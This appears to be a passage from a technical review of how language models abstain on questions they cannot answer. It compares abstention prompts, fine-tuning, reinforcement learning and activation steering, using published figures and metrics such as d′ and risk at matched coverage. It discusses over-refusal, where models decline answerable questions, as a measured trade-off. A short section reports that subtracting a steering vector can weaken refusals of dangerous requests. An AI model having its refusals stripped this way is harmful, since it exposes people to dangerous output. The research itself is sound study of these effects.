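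Some of this may come from the set-up, because the researchers ended s1.1's reasoning by adding the words "Final Answer:", which encourages an answer. OpenAI's o1, which they ran through its normal interface, had a recall of 0.66, no worse than most chat models, but it had no non-reasoning version to compare it with. When they raised o1's reasoning effort from low to high, its recall on three of the maths and science sets showed no consistent trend.

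More recent work supports the main finding in models that were prompted to abstain, a setup closer to this report's subject. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) told every model that the task might lack information and that, if it did, the model should abstain and stop reasoning as soon as possible. They compared reasoning and chat versions from six model families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 questions. Half came from AbstentionBench and half from QuestBench, a set of school maths problems with one quantity removed.

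The chat models were better at abstaining than at answering, while the reasoning models were better at answering than at abstaining. The reasoning models' chains of thought were at least as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones, even though the models identified the missing information within roughly the first quarter of the chain. They were explicitly instructed to stop at that point but mostly continued.

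Tsvilodub and colleagues also tested people, who were better than every reasoning model at spotting unanswerable questions and took no longer on them than on answerable ones. The comparison favors the people, because the 83 participants whose answers counted saw examples of both kinds of question and then chose between two buttons, "Answerable" and "Not definitively answerable". The models had to stop and object without being prompted.

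Asking a model to reason can affect abstention differently from training it to reason. In *CLEAR* (2026), a study of 17 models on medical multiple-choice questions, prompting for step-by-step reasoning raised abstention in most models, and by more than it raised accuracy. GPT-4 Turbo also abstained more on Abstain-QA when told to think step by step. But *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025), which tests questions about a robot's surroundings, found that a prompt to think helped a 2-billion-parameter model slightly and made models of 8 to 32 billion parameters worse. Reasoning probably helps when it can expose the flaw in a question, but training that rewards only finished answers counteracts this benefit.

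### What a system prompt adds

Kirichenko and colleagues also tried to raise abstention with a system prompt, text that a developer places before the conversation. Their long prompt, adapted from one in the CoCoNot project, includes an ordinary instruction to say "I don't know" and not guess when the evidence is insufficient. It also gives the model a knowledge cutoff date, tells it not to offer personal opinions, and asks it to query questions that are nonsensical, underspecified or based on wrong assumptions. For multiple-choice questions, it tells the model to pick an option only if the question is well specified.

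Each of those clauses matches one or more of the benchmark's six scenarios. A user who writes "answer only if you are certain" gives a model much less guidance. The system prompt raised recall in both chat and reasoning models without a significant loss of precision. The researchers recommend it as a practical measure but doubt that it fixes the underlying inability to reason about uncertainty.

Li and colleagues ran AbstentionBench with and without an explicit abstention instruction on models before and after maths training, so their results can be used to check that doubt. They publish recall, precision and the overall abstention rate. Multiplying the abstention rate by precision gives the share of all questions that the model rightly declined. Dividing that share by recall gives the share that called for abstention, about 47 per cent. The over-abstention rate and J can be calculated from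 these figures.

| Share declined: unanswerable / answerable | No instruction | J | d′ | With instruction | J | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B base | 37% / 4% | 0.33 | 1.4 | 60% / 13% | 0.47 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3 8B base | 33% / 4% | 0.29 | 1.3 | 55% / 10% | 0.44 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3 14B base | 39% / 4% | 0.35 | 1.5 | 60% / 9% | 0.51 | 1.6 |
| Qwen3 4B, maths-trained | 43% / 4% | 0.40 | 1.6 | 63% / 10% | 0.53 | 1.6 |
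| Qwen3 8B, maths-trained | 47% / 5% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 61% / 8% | 0.53 | 1.7 |
| Qwen3 14B, maths-trained | 45% / 3% | 0.42 | 1.8 | 50% / 4% | 0.46 | 1.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 40% / 6% | 0.34 | 1.3 | 54% / 13% | 0.41 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, maths-trained | 31% / 4% | 0.27 | 1.2 | 42% / 8% | 0.34 | 1.2 |

The instruction raised J in every row. This doesn't yet mean that the models became better at telling the two kinds of question apart, because J also rises when a cautious model simply lowers the amount of doubt it needs before abstaining. The column marked d′ ("d prime"), a measure from signal detection theory, separates the two effects. It assumes that every question produces some amount of doubt, that doubt follows a normal distribution with the same spread for answerable and unanswerable questions, and that the model abstains above a cut-off. Then

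d′ = z(share of unanswerable declined) − z(share of answerable declined),

where z turns a share into the matching point on the normal curve. The result is the distance between the two kinds of question in standard deviations, and 0 means the model can't tell them apart. For Qwen3 14B base with no instruction, z(0.387) is −0.29 and z(0.035) is −1.81, which gives 1.5.

The instruction hardly changed d′ in any row. This suggests that it moved the cut-off without changing the models' ability to tell the questions apart. Pan and colleagues reached the same conclusion about factual questions with a different calculation and different models. Small differences in d′ are not meaningful here, because the calculation makes the strong assumption of normal curves of equal width and the figures pool 20 very different datasets. Still, such small changes in all eight rows are unlikely to be a coincidence.

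Moving the cut-off was worthwhile here because, without an instruction, these models declined only about 3 to 6 per cent of good questions and failed to decline more than half of the bad ones. For a model that already declines many questions, the same shift would mostly replace right answers with refusals.

The gain also varies between models in ways that are hard to predict. The instruction raised recall by 21 points in Qwen3 14B before maths training and by only 5 points afterwards. Most of that change came with the supervised stage of the training. Before any reinforcement learning, the model's recall with the instruction had already fallen from 59.5 to 50.8 per cent. It had been trained on about 9,500 worked solutions, and seems to have become less responsive to an instruction not to produce one. Larger models didn't respond more strongly than smaller ones at either stage.

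The instruction worked on the Qwen3 base models, which is a little surprising because they have had no instruction tuning. Developers now train base models on text that includes many instructions and dialogues, and that may be enough for the instruction to work.

### Where a prompt helps most and least

An abstention prompt can't do much for questions that models already decline. On BIG-Bench's Known Unknowns, a small set of plainly unanswerable questions, the models that Kirichenko and colleagues tested were close to perfect with no prompt. On MediQ, a set of medical questions from which the researchers had removed the patient's details but not the answer options, recall was close to zero. MediQ leaves the most room for improvement, but a general request for certainty seems less likely to help there than the specific rule about multiple-choice questions in the researchers' system prompt.

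In the prompt experiments, the instruction helped most when the supplied text showed that the answer was missing, as in Hintsanen's tests. It helped less with the obscure facts in PopQA and least with the hard questions in SimpleQA-Verified. The studies used different models and prompts, so this ranking is rough.

Questions about invented things fall between these cases, and the results depend heavily on the wording. In *PhantomBench*, models hallucinated on 33.4 per cent of questions when asked what a non-existent concept means, and on 16.2 per cent when asked whether it exists. So about half of the fabrications occurred even though the model could often identify the concept as non-existent when asked directly. A prompt telling the model to check first that the thing exists might therefore work better than one telling it to be certain. This is a conjecture, and greater caution has a drawback,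 because the models in *PhantomBench* that declined most questions about invented concepts also tended to decline more questions about real ones.

### Models released in 2026

Newer models still differ in how often they abstain. *Jais 3* (2026), the technical report on a family of Arabic-centred models, measures how often each model abstains rather than guesses on the SimpleQA-Verified questions it fails to answer correctly. All six Jais 3 models mostly abstained, at every size. Most of the other open models, and two of the three frontier models, guessed almost every time. These are the developer's own figures, and a model that declined everything would get a perfect score on this measure, so the report plots it against a score for knowledge. All the models used high-effort reasoning, so long reasoning doesn't rule out abstention if training rewards abstaining.

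Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, tested eight current models on 194 multiple-choice questions from research papers about the Arctic. Every question had four answers and a fifth option, "I abstain from answering", so all the models were equally free to abstain. Each question appeared in two versions, one with the right answer among the options and one with a wrong answer in its place. The table converts the published rates into approximate outcomes per 100 questions.

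| | Right answer listed: right | Wrong | Declined | Right answer removed: declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 34 | 3 | 63 | 74 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30 | 21 | 49 | 51 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 40 | 19 | 41 | 48 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 44 | 20 | 36 | 47 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 56 | 38 | 6 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 57 | 37 | 6 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58 | 42 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52 | 48 | 0 | 2 |

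Given identically worded permission to decline, one OpenAI model declined 63 per cent of the questions and two others declined almost none. The size of the permission's effect depends on the model's training.

Wilcox and colleagues count every abstention in the "right answer listed" version as false abstention. That is too harsh, since a model that doesn't know the answer has good reason to decline even when the answer is on the list. When GPT-6 Astra did answer, it was right about 92 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Per 100 questions, Astra gave 24 fewer right answers than Sol and 39 fewer wrong ones, which is an improvement if a wrong answer is more than about 0.6 times as bad as a right answer is good. The figures don't show how well Astra chose which questions to decline, because nobody made it guess on those, and it might have got most of them right too.

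The test also can't measure the effect of permission to abstain, because models always had that option. For recent closed models, the clearest comparison with and without that permission is still the I-CALM experiment on PopQA.

All eight models abstained more often when the right answer was missing from the list, by 5 points on average. After correction for testing eight models, the increase was statistically significant only for Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, at about 11 points each. Even Astra's increase was small. It had picked the right answer to 34 questions in 100 when that answer was listed, so it should have detected that the answer was missing from all 34. Its abstentions rose by only 11 and its wrong answers by 23, so it chose another option on about two-thirds of the questions it had seemed to know.

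Some of those right answers may have been educated guesses by elimination, in which case the model would have had no firm answer in mind to look for among the options. The questions are also less reliable than they could be, because language models wrote and checked them and no Arctic scientist reviewed them. But the correct reply was always available, and even the most cautious of the eight models chose a wrong answer instead on most of the questions it had previously got right.

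## Comparisons with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Developers can also train a model to abstain, and researchers who do this usually report that it works better than an abstention prompt. But a trained model can score higher because it gives better answers or answers fewer questions, even if it is no better at judging when to say "I don't know".

### Early comparisons with Llama 2

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Rejection Improves Reliability*, tested Llama 2 Chat 7B on arithmetic problems, school mathematics problems from GSM8K, and TriviaQA. One baseline left the system prompt empty. Another used Meta's default system prompt for Llama 2, which mostly asks for safe and respectful replies and only at the end tells the model not to share false information when it doesn't know the answer. A further baseline put ten examples before the question, five that the model could answer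 and five that it could not, with refusals as the answers to the second five. The researchers used Meta's text unchanged and picked the examples at random, so neither prompt was tuned.

Their method, reinforcement learning from knowledge feedback (RLKF), samples several replies to each training question. The training then favours answering questions the model always gets right and refusing those it never gets right. They also tried supervised fine-tuning, which trained the model to imitate the preferred replies to the arithmetic questions. The table converts their published scores into outcomes per 100 questions.

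| Right / wrong / refused | Arithmetic | GSM8K | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty system prompt | 36 / 59 / 5 | 25 / 74 / 2 | 59 / 39 / 2 |
| Meta's cautious system prompt | 24 / 31 / 45 | 10 / 36 / 54 | 42 / 36 / 21 |
| Ten examples | 37 / 55 / 8 | 8 / 35 / 58 | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 52 / 38 / 10 | 5 / 16 / 80 | – |
| RLKF | 32 / 12 / 56 | 17 / 40 / 43 | 50 / 18 / 32 |

(Rounding makes some entries add up to 99 or 101.)

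The cautious system prompt made the model refuse far more often, but did little to single out the questions it would have got wrong. On TriviaQA the prompt removed 16.5 right answers per 100 questions and only 2.5 wrong ones. Withholding the same number of answers at random would have removed about 11.5 right answers and 7.5 wrong ones. On arithmetic the prompt did slightly better than random withholding. Xu and colleagues sorted the arithmetic problems by type and found that the original model refused easy ones about as often as hard ones. After RLKF it refused fewer additions and subtractions and more multiplications and divisions.

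Differences in coverage cannot fully explain RLKF's lead on arithmetic. Even if only wrong answers were removed from the cautious prompt's output until it answered about 44 questions in 100, as RLKF does, 24 of the 44 would be right, or 55 per cent, compared with 73 per cent for RLKF.

The supervised version solved 16 more arithmetic problems than the model with no system prompt, presumably because it had been trained on arithmetic. That gain is unrelated to abstaining. The supervised version also refused 80 per cent of the GSM8K problems, which it had not been trained on. A prompt can cause too many refusals too, but a developer can easily delete it.

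The researchers also tested a model with no further training, sampling ten replies to each question and keeping an answer only if enough of them agreed. On GSM8K this left 20 right answers and 23 wrong ones per 100 questions. That is more right answers and fewer wrong ones than RLKF, but it takes ten times the computation per question.

Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023), in *Alignment for Honesty*, also worked with Llama 2 Chat. Their prompt told the model that if it did not know the answer, it was appropriate to apologize and say that it could not provide one. To fine-tune the model, they sampled several replies to each of 8,000 TriviaQA questions, then taught it to answer the questions it got right often enough and decline the rest. They conclude that prompts alone are not sufficient, but they studied only one wording and warn that results from prompting "can be easily influenced by the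 prompts used".

Yang and colleagues' honesty score is essentially J on another scale. It averages the share of unknown questions that the model declines and the share of known questions that it does not decline, which comes to (1 + J)/2. A model that abstains at random therefore scores 50 per cent. Yang and colleagues decide which questions a model knows from the answers it gave before being asked to abstain, so the prompted and fine-tuned versions face nearly the same test. According to Zhang and colleagues, *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) builds its training data in a similar way, by finding the questions a model misses and labelling them "I don't know".

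### TruthRL and its prompting baseline

Later researchers moved from imitation to reinforcement learning with a simple reward. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, so answering scores better than abstaining on average only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. Xu and colleagues had tried the same three rewards with an older algorithm. On arithmetic, their trained model gave 28 right answers and 32 wrong ones per 100 questions, hardly better than the cautious prompt.

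In their prompting baseline, Wei and colleagues instruct the model to reason step by step, to reply "I don't know" if it is uncertain or doesn't know the answer, and to reply "invalid question" if the question rests on a false premise. They trained models on one question set, CRAG, and tested them on CRAG and three others. In the table, R-Tuning is supervised fine-tuning that labels a question "I don't know" if the model missed it in all 256 attempts. "Accuracy only" is reinforcement learning that gives an abstention no more reward than a wrong answer.

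| Llama 3.1 8B, average of four question sets | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt alone | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 62% |
| R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% | 63% |
| RLKF | 24.9% | 34.7% | 40.4% | 58% |
| Accuracy only | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% | 63% |
| TruthRL | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 40% |

TruthRL gave almost as many right answers as the prompted model and 33 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions. For Qwen2.5 7B, wrong answers similarly fell from 61 to 13, and right answers fell from 23 to 19. When the researchers supplied retrieved documents with the questions, Llama's right answers rose from 38 to 44 and its wrong answers fell from 54 to 19.

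Training had a smaller advantage over prompting in larger models. On CRAG, TruthRL cut wrong answers by 21 to 29 percentage points in four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, but by only 9 points in Qwen2.5 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. With the prompt alone, those two larger models had error rates of 26% or 27%, compared with 38% to 45% for the smaller ones. Most tests that compare prompting with training use models of 8 billion parameters or fewer, so they probably overstate how much training would help a frontier model.

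Training also received more effort than prompting. Wei and colleagues searched over three batch sizes, six learning rates and up to three passes through the data for the training, but report only one wording of the prompt. Wording can matter a great deal. Their prompt made Llama 3.1 8B abstain on 15 per cent of questions, while Zong and colleagues found that an equally plain instruction made the previous version, Llama 3 8B, decline nearly everything on PopQA. When the researchers sampled more replies from the prompted model in *TruthRL* and took the majority verdict, it gave more right answers, fewer wrong ones and more abstentions, without any training.

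### Scores at different coverage

Wei and colleagues rank methods by accuracy minus the hallucination rate. By that score, R-Tuning beats the prompt for Llama 3.1 8B, at −13.6 against −20.9. But 62 or 63 per cent of the answers were wrong with either method, so R-Tuning scored higher only because it answered fewer questions. Randomly discarding the prompted model's answers until it answered as few questions as the R-Tuning model would have raised its score to −13.2, slightly better than R-Tuning's.

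TruthRL clearly passes this test, since its risk is 22 points lower than the prompted model's. Part of that gap probably comes from coverage, because TruthRL answers 52 per cent of the questions and the prompted model answers 85 per cent. If a perfect filter removed only wrong answers from the prompted model's output until its coverage matched TruthRL's, its risk would be about 38 per cent, just below TruthRL's 40. No real filter is perfect, but the published figures alone are not enough to separate the effect of training from the effect of answering fewer questions.

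Coverage happened to match almost exactly in a study of the strict instruction. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) told their models to "Answer only if you are certain, else choose I Don't Know." They used MedMCQA, a set of four-option medical entrance exam questions, and added "I Don't Know" as a fifth option. They then trained the models with the same three kinds of reward as TruthRL, but varied the reward for abstaining.

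| Qwen3 4B on MedMCQA | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no "I Don't Know" option | 67.5% | 32.5% | – |
| Untrained, with the instruction | 65.4% | 27.3% | 7.3% |
| Trained, abstention reward −0.5 | 60.6% | 39.3% | 0% |
| Trained, abstention reward −0.25 | 60.0% | 33.3% | 6.5% |
| Trained, abstention reward 0 | 55.7% | 27.0% | 16.0% |
| Trained, abstention reward 0.3 | 48.0% | 10.3% | 41.0% |

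With a reward of −0.25, the trained model answered about as many questions as the instructed one but got 60 right instead of 65. With a reward of 0, it gave as many wrong answers as the instructed model and ten fewer right ones. Only the most cautious version has an advantage over the instruction. It gave 17 fewer right answers and 17 fewer wrong ones, so it is the better choice if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good.

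The test set had only about 100 questions, so a gap of five or six points is five or six questions and could easily be due to chance. For Granite 3.3 2B, the other model, the instruction and the −0.25 reward gave nearly identical risks of 52 and 50 per cent. The comparison therefore doesn't support the claim that training beats the instruction at equal coverage, but it doesn't show that the instruction is better either.

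The rewards also worked unevenly. Granite declined 7 per cent of questions when the abstention reward was −0.25, 78 per cent when it was 0, and all of them when it was 0.3.

Jha and colleagues found a different problem on open-ended mathematics questions. Granite abstained on only 0.03 per cent of them when given the instruction, and on none after training with a reward of −0.25, although the training made it much better at mathematics, with 66 per cent of its answers right. The researchers explain that reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model sometimes shows, and Granite almost never said "I don't know". They had to fine-tune it first on data in which a random 30 per cent of the answers read "I don't know". The instruction can therefore contribute to this kind of training as well as being an alternative to it, by producing abstentions for the reward to strengthen.

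### Answering ability and distinguishing ability

Zhang and colleagues test whether a trained model abstains better or just answers better by comparing it with the untrained model it came from. They apply an external filter to the untrained model's answers until the two models have equal coverage. At equal coverage, a model can have lower risk only by producing fewer wrong answers in the first place or by withholding more of them.

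Let r₀ be the share of questions the untrained model gets wrong when it answers them all, and c the coverage after abstention. The number of wrong answers left equals the original number, minus those that training corrected (after subtracting any right answers that it spoiled), minus those the model now withholds. Dividing by the number of questions answered gives

risk = r₀/c − G_ans − ((1 − c)/c) × G_dis.

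G_ans, the answering ability, is the net number of corrected answers divided by the number of questions answered. G_dis, the distinguishing ability, is the share of withheld questions that the untrained model would have answered incorrectly. A method that abstains at random has an average G_dis of r₀.

In the earlier example, the model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong. Prompt B withholds 30 answers, 25 of them wrong, and changes none of the others. Its G_ans is 0 and its G_dis is 25/30, or 83 per cent, so the formula gives a risk of 0.571 − 0 − 0.357, or 21 per cent, as before. If a trained model withholds the same 30 answers but has also learned the answers to five questions that the original got wrong, its G_dis is still 83 per cent, its G_ans is 5/70, or 7 per cent, and its risk falls to 14 per cent. The lower risk makes it look better at abstaining, although it declined the same questions.

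The researchers trained Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B with TruthRL's rewards, separately on Natural Questions, PopQA and TriviaQA. They then filtered the untrained models' answers by several confidence scores, including the average probability the model gave to the words of its answer and the probability of "True", which Moon's filter also used.

The strongest of the three, semantic entropy, measures how much a model's replies differ in meaning. The researchers sampled ten more replies to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and computed −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of replies in each group. If all ten have the same meaning, the entropy is 0. If seven are Lisbon and three are Porto, it is 0.61, and if all ten differ, it is 2.30. The filter withholds the answers with the highest entropy.

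| Average over nine pairs of model and question set | G_dis | G_ans |
|---|---|---|
| Random withholding | about 55% | 0 |
| Untrained, filtered by word probability | 59.5% | 0 |
| Untrained, filtered by probability of "True" | 74.8% | 0 |
| Untrained, filtered by semantic entropy | 84.6% | 0 |
| TruthRL | 84.3% | 5.1% |

(The figure for random withholding is the untrained models' average error rate, worked out from the published risks. The filters' measured G_ans differed from 0 by a few hundredths of a point, because of small variations between runs.)

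TruthRL chooses when to abstain about as well as semantic entropy does. The two differ by less than 1.4 points in all nine pairs, and neither is consistently ahead. TruthRL still had lower risk, 26.9 per cent on average against 31.3. That lead comes from its answers, since its G_ans was positive in all nine pairs. Compared with the word-probability filter, TruthRL seems to have learned a great deal about when to abstain, but that filter is barely better than chance.

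Wei and colleagues' own results include a similar case. On questions that ask a model to compare two named things, TruthRL raised correct answers from 50 to 69 per cent and lowered wrong answers from 40 to 17 per cent. Abstentions rose by only 4 points, so most of the improvement came from answering more questions correctly.

Other kinds of abstention training did worse than the filter. At R-Tuning's coverage, its average risk was 29.0 per cent, compared with 23.6 for the untrained model filtered by semantic entropy. UCPO, a newer reinforcement learning method, had a risk of 32.0 per cent, compared with 24.6 for the filter. The researchers therefore suggest training a model only for accuracy and leaving abstention to a filter. The best version of this approach had an average risk 1.5 points lower than TruthRL's and beat it in 17 of 27 comparisons.

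The split can misclassify abstentions because it depends on whether the untrained model got the question wrong. If training has since taught the model the answer and it still declines, that counts as a good abstention. The evidence also covers only short factual questions and models of 7 or 8 billion parameters.

### What the split implies for a prompt

A prompt gives a model no practice and teaches it no lasting facts, so its G_ans should be close to zero. It can even be negative. When Jha and colleagues told Granite to answer mathematics questions only if certain, the share it answered correctly fell from 49.6 to 46.0 per cent, although it hardly ever abstained. Any benefit from an abstention prompt must therefore come from distinguishing ability. A prompt whose risk was five points higher than TruthRL's at matched coverage might still be just as good at choosing which questions to decline.

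No one has published G_dis for a prompt, but earlier results allow rough estimates if we assume that the instruction made the models withhold some answers without changing any. In the PopQA test by Zong and colleagues, the plain instruction removed about 21 wrong answers and 8 right ones per 100 questions from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's output. That gives a G_dis of roughly 70 per cent, compared with 44 per cent for random withholding. In the MedMCQA test, the strict instruction removed 5.2 wrong answers and 2.1 right ones per 100 questions from Qwen3 4B's output, for a G_dis of about 70 per cent, compared with 32.5 per cent for random withholding.

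Gemini's coverage of 70 per cent and original error rate of 44 per cent on PopQA are close to the 73 and roughly 40 per cent for Qwen2.5 7B on TriviaQA in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. In that experiment, G_dis was 44 per cent for the filter based on word probability, 75 per cent for the one based on the probability of "True" and 87 per cent for the one based on semantic entropy. The instruction therefore seems to select answers about as well as the "True" filter and less well than semantic entropy. This comparison is only suggestive because the models and question sets differ. Semantic entropy also needs eleven replies per question, while the instruction needs one.

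Semantic entropy uses only the untrained model's own replies and still matches TruthRL, which suggests that a model already contains most of the information it needs to abstain well. Some of that information might emerge only from comparing many replies, in which case a model writing a single reply could not use it. But Zhang and colleagues also tried a probe, a small classifier applied to the model's internal state at the end of one reply. At TruthRL's coverage, the untrained models filtered by the probe had an average risk of 31.5 per cent, practically the same as with semantic entropy. So if an abstention prompt fails on these questions, the main reason is probably not that the model lacks information about its own errors.

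Each trained model, like each prompt wording, gives a single level of coverage, and adjusting the reward for abstaining may change that level only slightly. When Zhang and colleagues retrained TruthRL with abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5, coverage changed by less than five points in eight of the nine pairs. Training a model with the threshold in the prompt gave He and colleagues a much wider range of coverage.

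### Trained models that also receive the instruction

Most of these studies compare a prompt with the same prompt plus training, not with training alone, because the trained models also receive the "I don't know" instruction at test time. The table shows which combinations three of the studies tested.

| | Untrained, no instruction | Untrained, with instruction | Trained to abstain, no instruction | Trained to abstain, with instruction |
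|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | no | yes | no | yes |
| Jha and colleagues | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Zhang and colleagues (TruthRL and UCPO) | yes | no | no | yes |

Wei and colleagues gave the instruction to every model in their main test, so they can show what training adds to it but not what it does by itself. None of the three studies tested an abstention-trained model without the instruction. This omission matters because the main reason for developers to train abstention instead of prompting for it is to have a model admit ignorance when the user hasn't asked it to.

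Zhang and colleagues gave the untrained models a prompt that asked only for a short answer, while TruthRL's prompt also told the model to say "I don't know" if uncertain. Their main result therefore mixes any effect of that instruction with the effect of training. The instruction could have inflated TruthRL's distinguishing ability, or lowered its answering ability if it made some answers worse.

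For the same reason, their risk–coverage curves include no prompted, untrained model. Zong et al. and Moon each compared a prompted model with a filter at matched coverage, but neither included a model trained to abstain or a filter as strong as semantic entropy.

The missing experiment is to run Zhang and colleagues' untrained models with their existing prompt that contains the abstention sentence. This would need no new training and would add one point to each of their nine plots. They already have the untrained models' answers without that sentence, so they could calculate G_ans and G_dis for the instruction directly. Asking for a best guess after each "I don't know", as Zong and colleagues do, would also show whether the instruction had changed the answers the models withheld. Repeating the run with several wordings would show whether the wordings differ in distinguishing ability or only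 in coverage.

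## Comparisons with activation steering

The main advantage of activation steering over a prompt is that a developer can adjust its strength. But it requires access to the model's activations, so people who can use a closed model only through its maker's interface can't steer it this way.

### How researchers obtain an abstention vector

Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, start from pairs of questions that are identical except in one place. For example, "Who wrote the novel *Pride and Prejudice*?" is about a real book, while "Who wrote the novel *Starlight Reverie*?" is about an invented one. They record the activations of one layer at the last token, just before the model replies. They average these activations over 64 questions of each kind, subtract one average from the other, and scale the result to a length of 1.

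Suppose a layer had only two activations, which averaged (5, 2) on invented subjects and (2, 6) on real ones. The difference is (3, −4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives the abstention vector, (0.6, −0.8). To steer with a strength of 10, the researchers would add (6, −8) to that layer's activations whenever the model handles a new question. Subtracting the vector should make the model abstain less. Each layer of Qwen3 4B, their main model, has 2,560 activations, but the arithmetic is the same.

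The two sets of questions need to be carefully matched because subtracting their activations captures every difference between them, including style and subject. Itai and colleagues also built a vector from two unrelated question sets, and it had a consistently smaller effect on abstention. Random vectors of the same length had no systematic effect.

Another method takes the vector from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that researchers train to rewrite a layer's activations as the sum of a few features from a large dictionary. For a layer with 4,096 activations, the dictionary might hold 32,768 features. Each feature has a fixed direction and a value that shows how active it is at a given token. Some features are active mainly in one recognizable situation, such as when the text contains a name the model has no information about. To steer with such a feature, researchers multiply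 its direction by a chosen strength and add the result to the activations.

### How strength sets the abstention rate

Itai and colleagues tried strengths from 2 to 32 at every layer of Qwen3 4B. Adding the vector in the middle layers made the model decline more questions about invented things, but also more about real ones. The effect grew with strength up to about 16. At 32, more than a tenth of the replies broke down, for example into repeated words. The useful range varies between models, and the researchers used much smaller strengths for Llama 3.2 3B, whose unscaled vectors were about a tenth as long.

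Abstention and over-abstention probably rise together because adding the same vector for every question works much like lowering the level of doubt at which the model abstains. The abstention instruction seemed to have a similar effect in the tests by Li and colleagues. The comparison is only approximate, since later layers can transform the added vector differently for different questions. But a higher abstention rate is no better evidence under steering than under a prompt that the model is picking out the questions it cannot answer.

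Steering intended to change one kind of abstention can also affect others. Itai and colleagues built separate vectors for ambiguous questions, invented subjects and harmful requests, and found that they partly overlap. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.19 between the vectors for invented subjects and harmful requests. When the researchers subtracted the harmful-request vector, the model named an actress for a film character who does not exist, although without steering it had said that it couldn't recall the character. They warn that using steering to reduce excessive abstention could also weaken a model's refusals of dangerous requests.

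### The unknown-entity feature and its re-test

*Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) re-tested the best-known example of steering towards "I don't know", which comes from *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando and colleagues, 2025). According to Che and Li, Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B to complete facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata. They called an entity known if the model got at least two facts right, and unknown if it got them all wrong. They then searched a sparse autoencoder for the features that best separated the two groups at the last token of the entity's name.

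When Ferrando and colleagues steered with the unknown-entity feature, the model declined nearly all questions about unknown entities. Steering with the known-entity feature made the model invent facts about a non-existent player it would otherwise have declined to discuss. They defined "unknown" by the model's own errors, so their unknown entities are closer to the hardest kind of unknown question than invented books are.

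Che and Li repeated the first experiment on 400 questions about unknown entities, adding the feature's direction at every token from the entity's name to the end of the prompt. They used a strength of 400, the low end of the published range. A language model judged the replies, and its labels agreed well with those of two human annotators on a separate sample. Che and Li also scored the same replies with the original rule, which looks for particular phrases.

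| Abstentions on 400 questions about unknown entities | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model judge | 132 (33.0%) | 316 (79.0%) |
| Original phrase rule | 130 (32.5%) | 369 (92.3%) |

Steering clearly raised abstention, but the size of the effect depends on the scoring. The two scoring methods almost agree on the unsteered replies but differ by 53 on the steered ones. The judge counted any reply that gave an answer as an answer, even if it hedged, so many of the 53 may be replies that express doubt and then answer. As with SelfAware, a phrase rule could favour whichever intervention makes the model use the expected phrases.

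Even the judge's count includes some poor replies. Of the 184 extra abstentions, 62 rejected the entity or the question's premise, for instance by claiming that the entity doesn't exist. Such a claim is usually false because the entities came from Wikidata, and a plain "I don't know" would serve the user better.

Steering at this strength also pushes the feature far beyond its normal range. On another 400 questions about unknown entities, the feature's median value without steering was 4.8 and its maximum was 31.7, whereas the published steering raises it to about 118. Che and Li set the feature to chosen values at only the last token of the entity's name. With no change, the model abstained on 148 questions. At 15.5, a high but natural value, it abstained on 154, a difference that chance could explain. At 118, it abstained on 196. The published steering, which acts on more tokens, increased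 abstentions much more than this.

The effect on known entities is harder to assess, because Che and Li applied the published strength only to questions about unknown ones. Their figures therefore can't be used to estimate J or how many correct answers would be lost at that strength. They tested a milder change on known entities, using 148 questions about known entities, each paired with a similar question about an unknown one. The model declined 41 more of the unknown questions than of the known ones. Che and Li then copied the feature's value from each unknown question into its known partner. This produced about five extra abstentions in 148, or 12 per cent of the gap, which is within the range of chance.

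A difference-in-means vector was much more effective in Llama 3.1 8B. Copying only the vector's natural strength closed 89 per cent of the gap in refusals between known and unknown entities, so the model declined questions about both almost equally often. In Gemma 2 2B the same method closed 27 per cent of the gap. A vector can therefore produce abstention without extreme values, but in Llama it did so on questions that the model should have answered. Whether steering works is a separate question from whether either model's internal circuits rely on these signals when it decides to answer.

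Che and Li compared steered models with unsteered ones and did not test an abstention instruction. Their 33 per cent baseline is the model's unprompted behaviour, so adding a one-sentence instruction might have achieved much of the rise to 79 per cent. Two studies they cite give reason for caution about steering in general. *AxBench* (Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that steering with sparse autoencoder features can do worse than simple prompting. Vicentino's (2026) replication on a Qwen model found that steering with a single feature did not improve calibration.

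### Prompt, steering and both on unanswerable images

*Dr. No* (Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026) directly compares activation steering to an abstention prompt. It tests LLaVA 1.6 Mistral 7B, a model that reads images as well as text, on UNK-VQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about pictures. Each question has three ordinary options and one labelled "Unanswerable", which is correct when the picture doesn't support any answer, for instance because someone has changed the object the question asks about.

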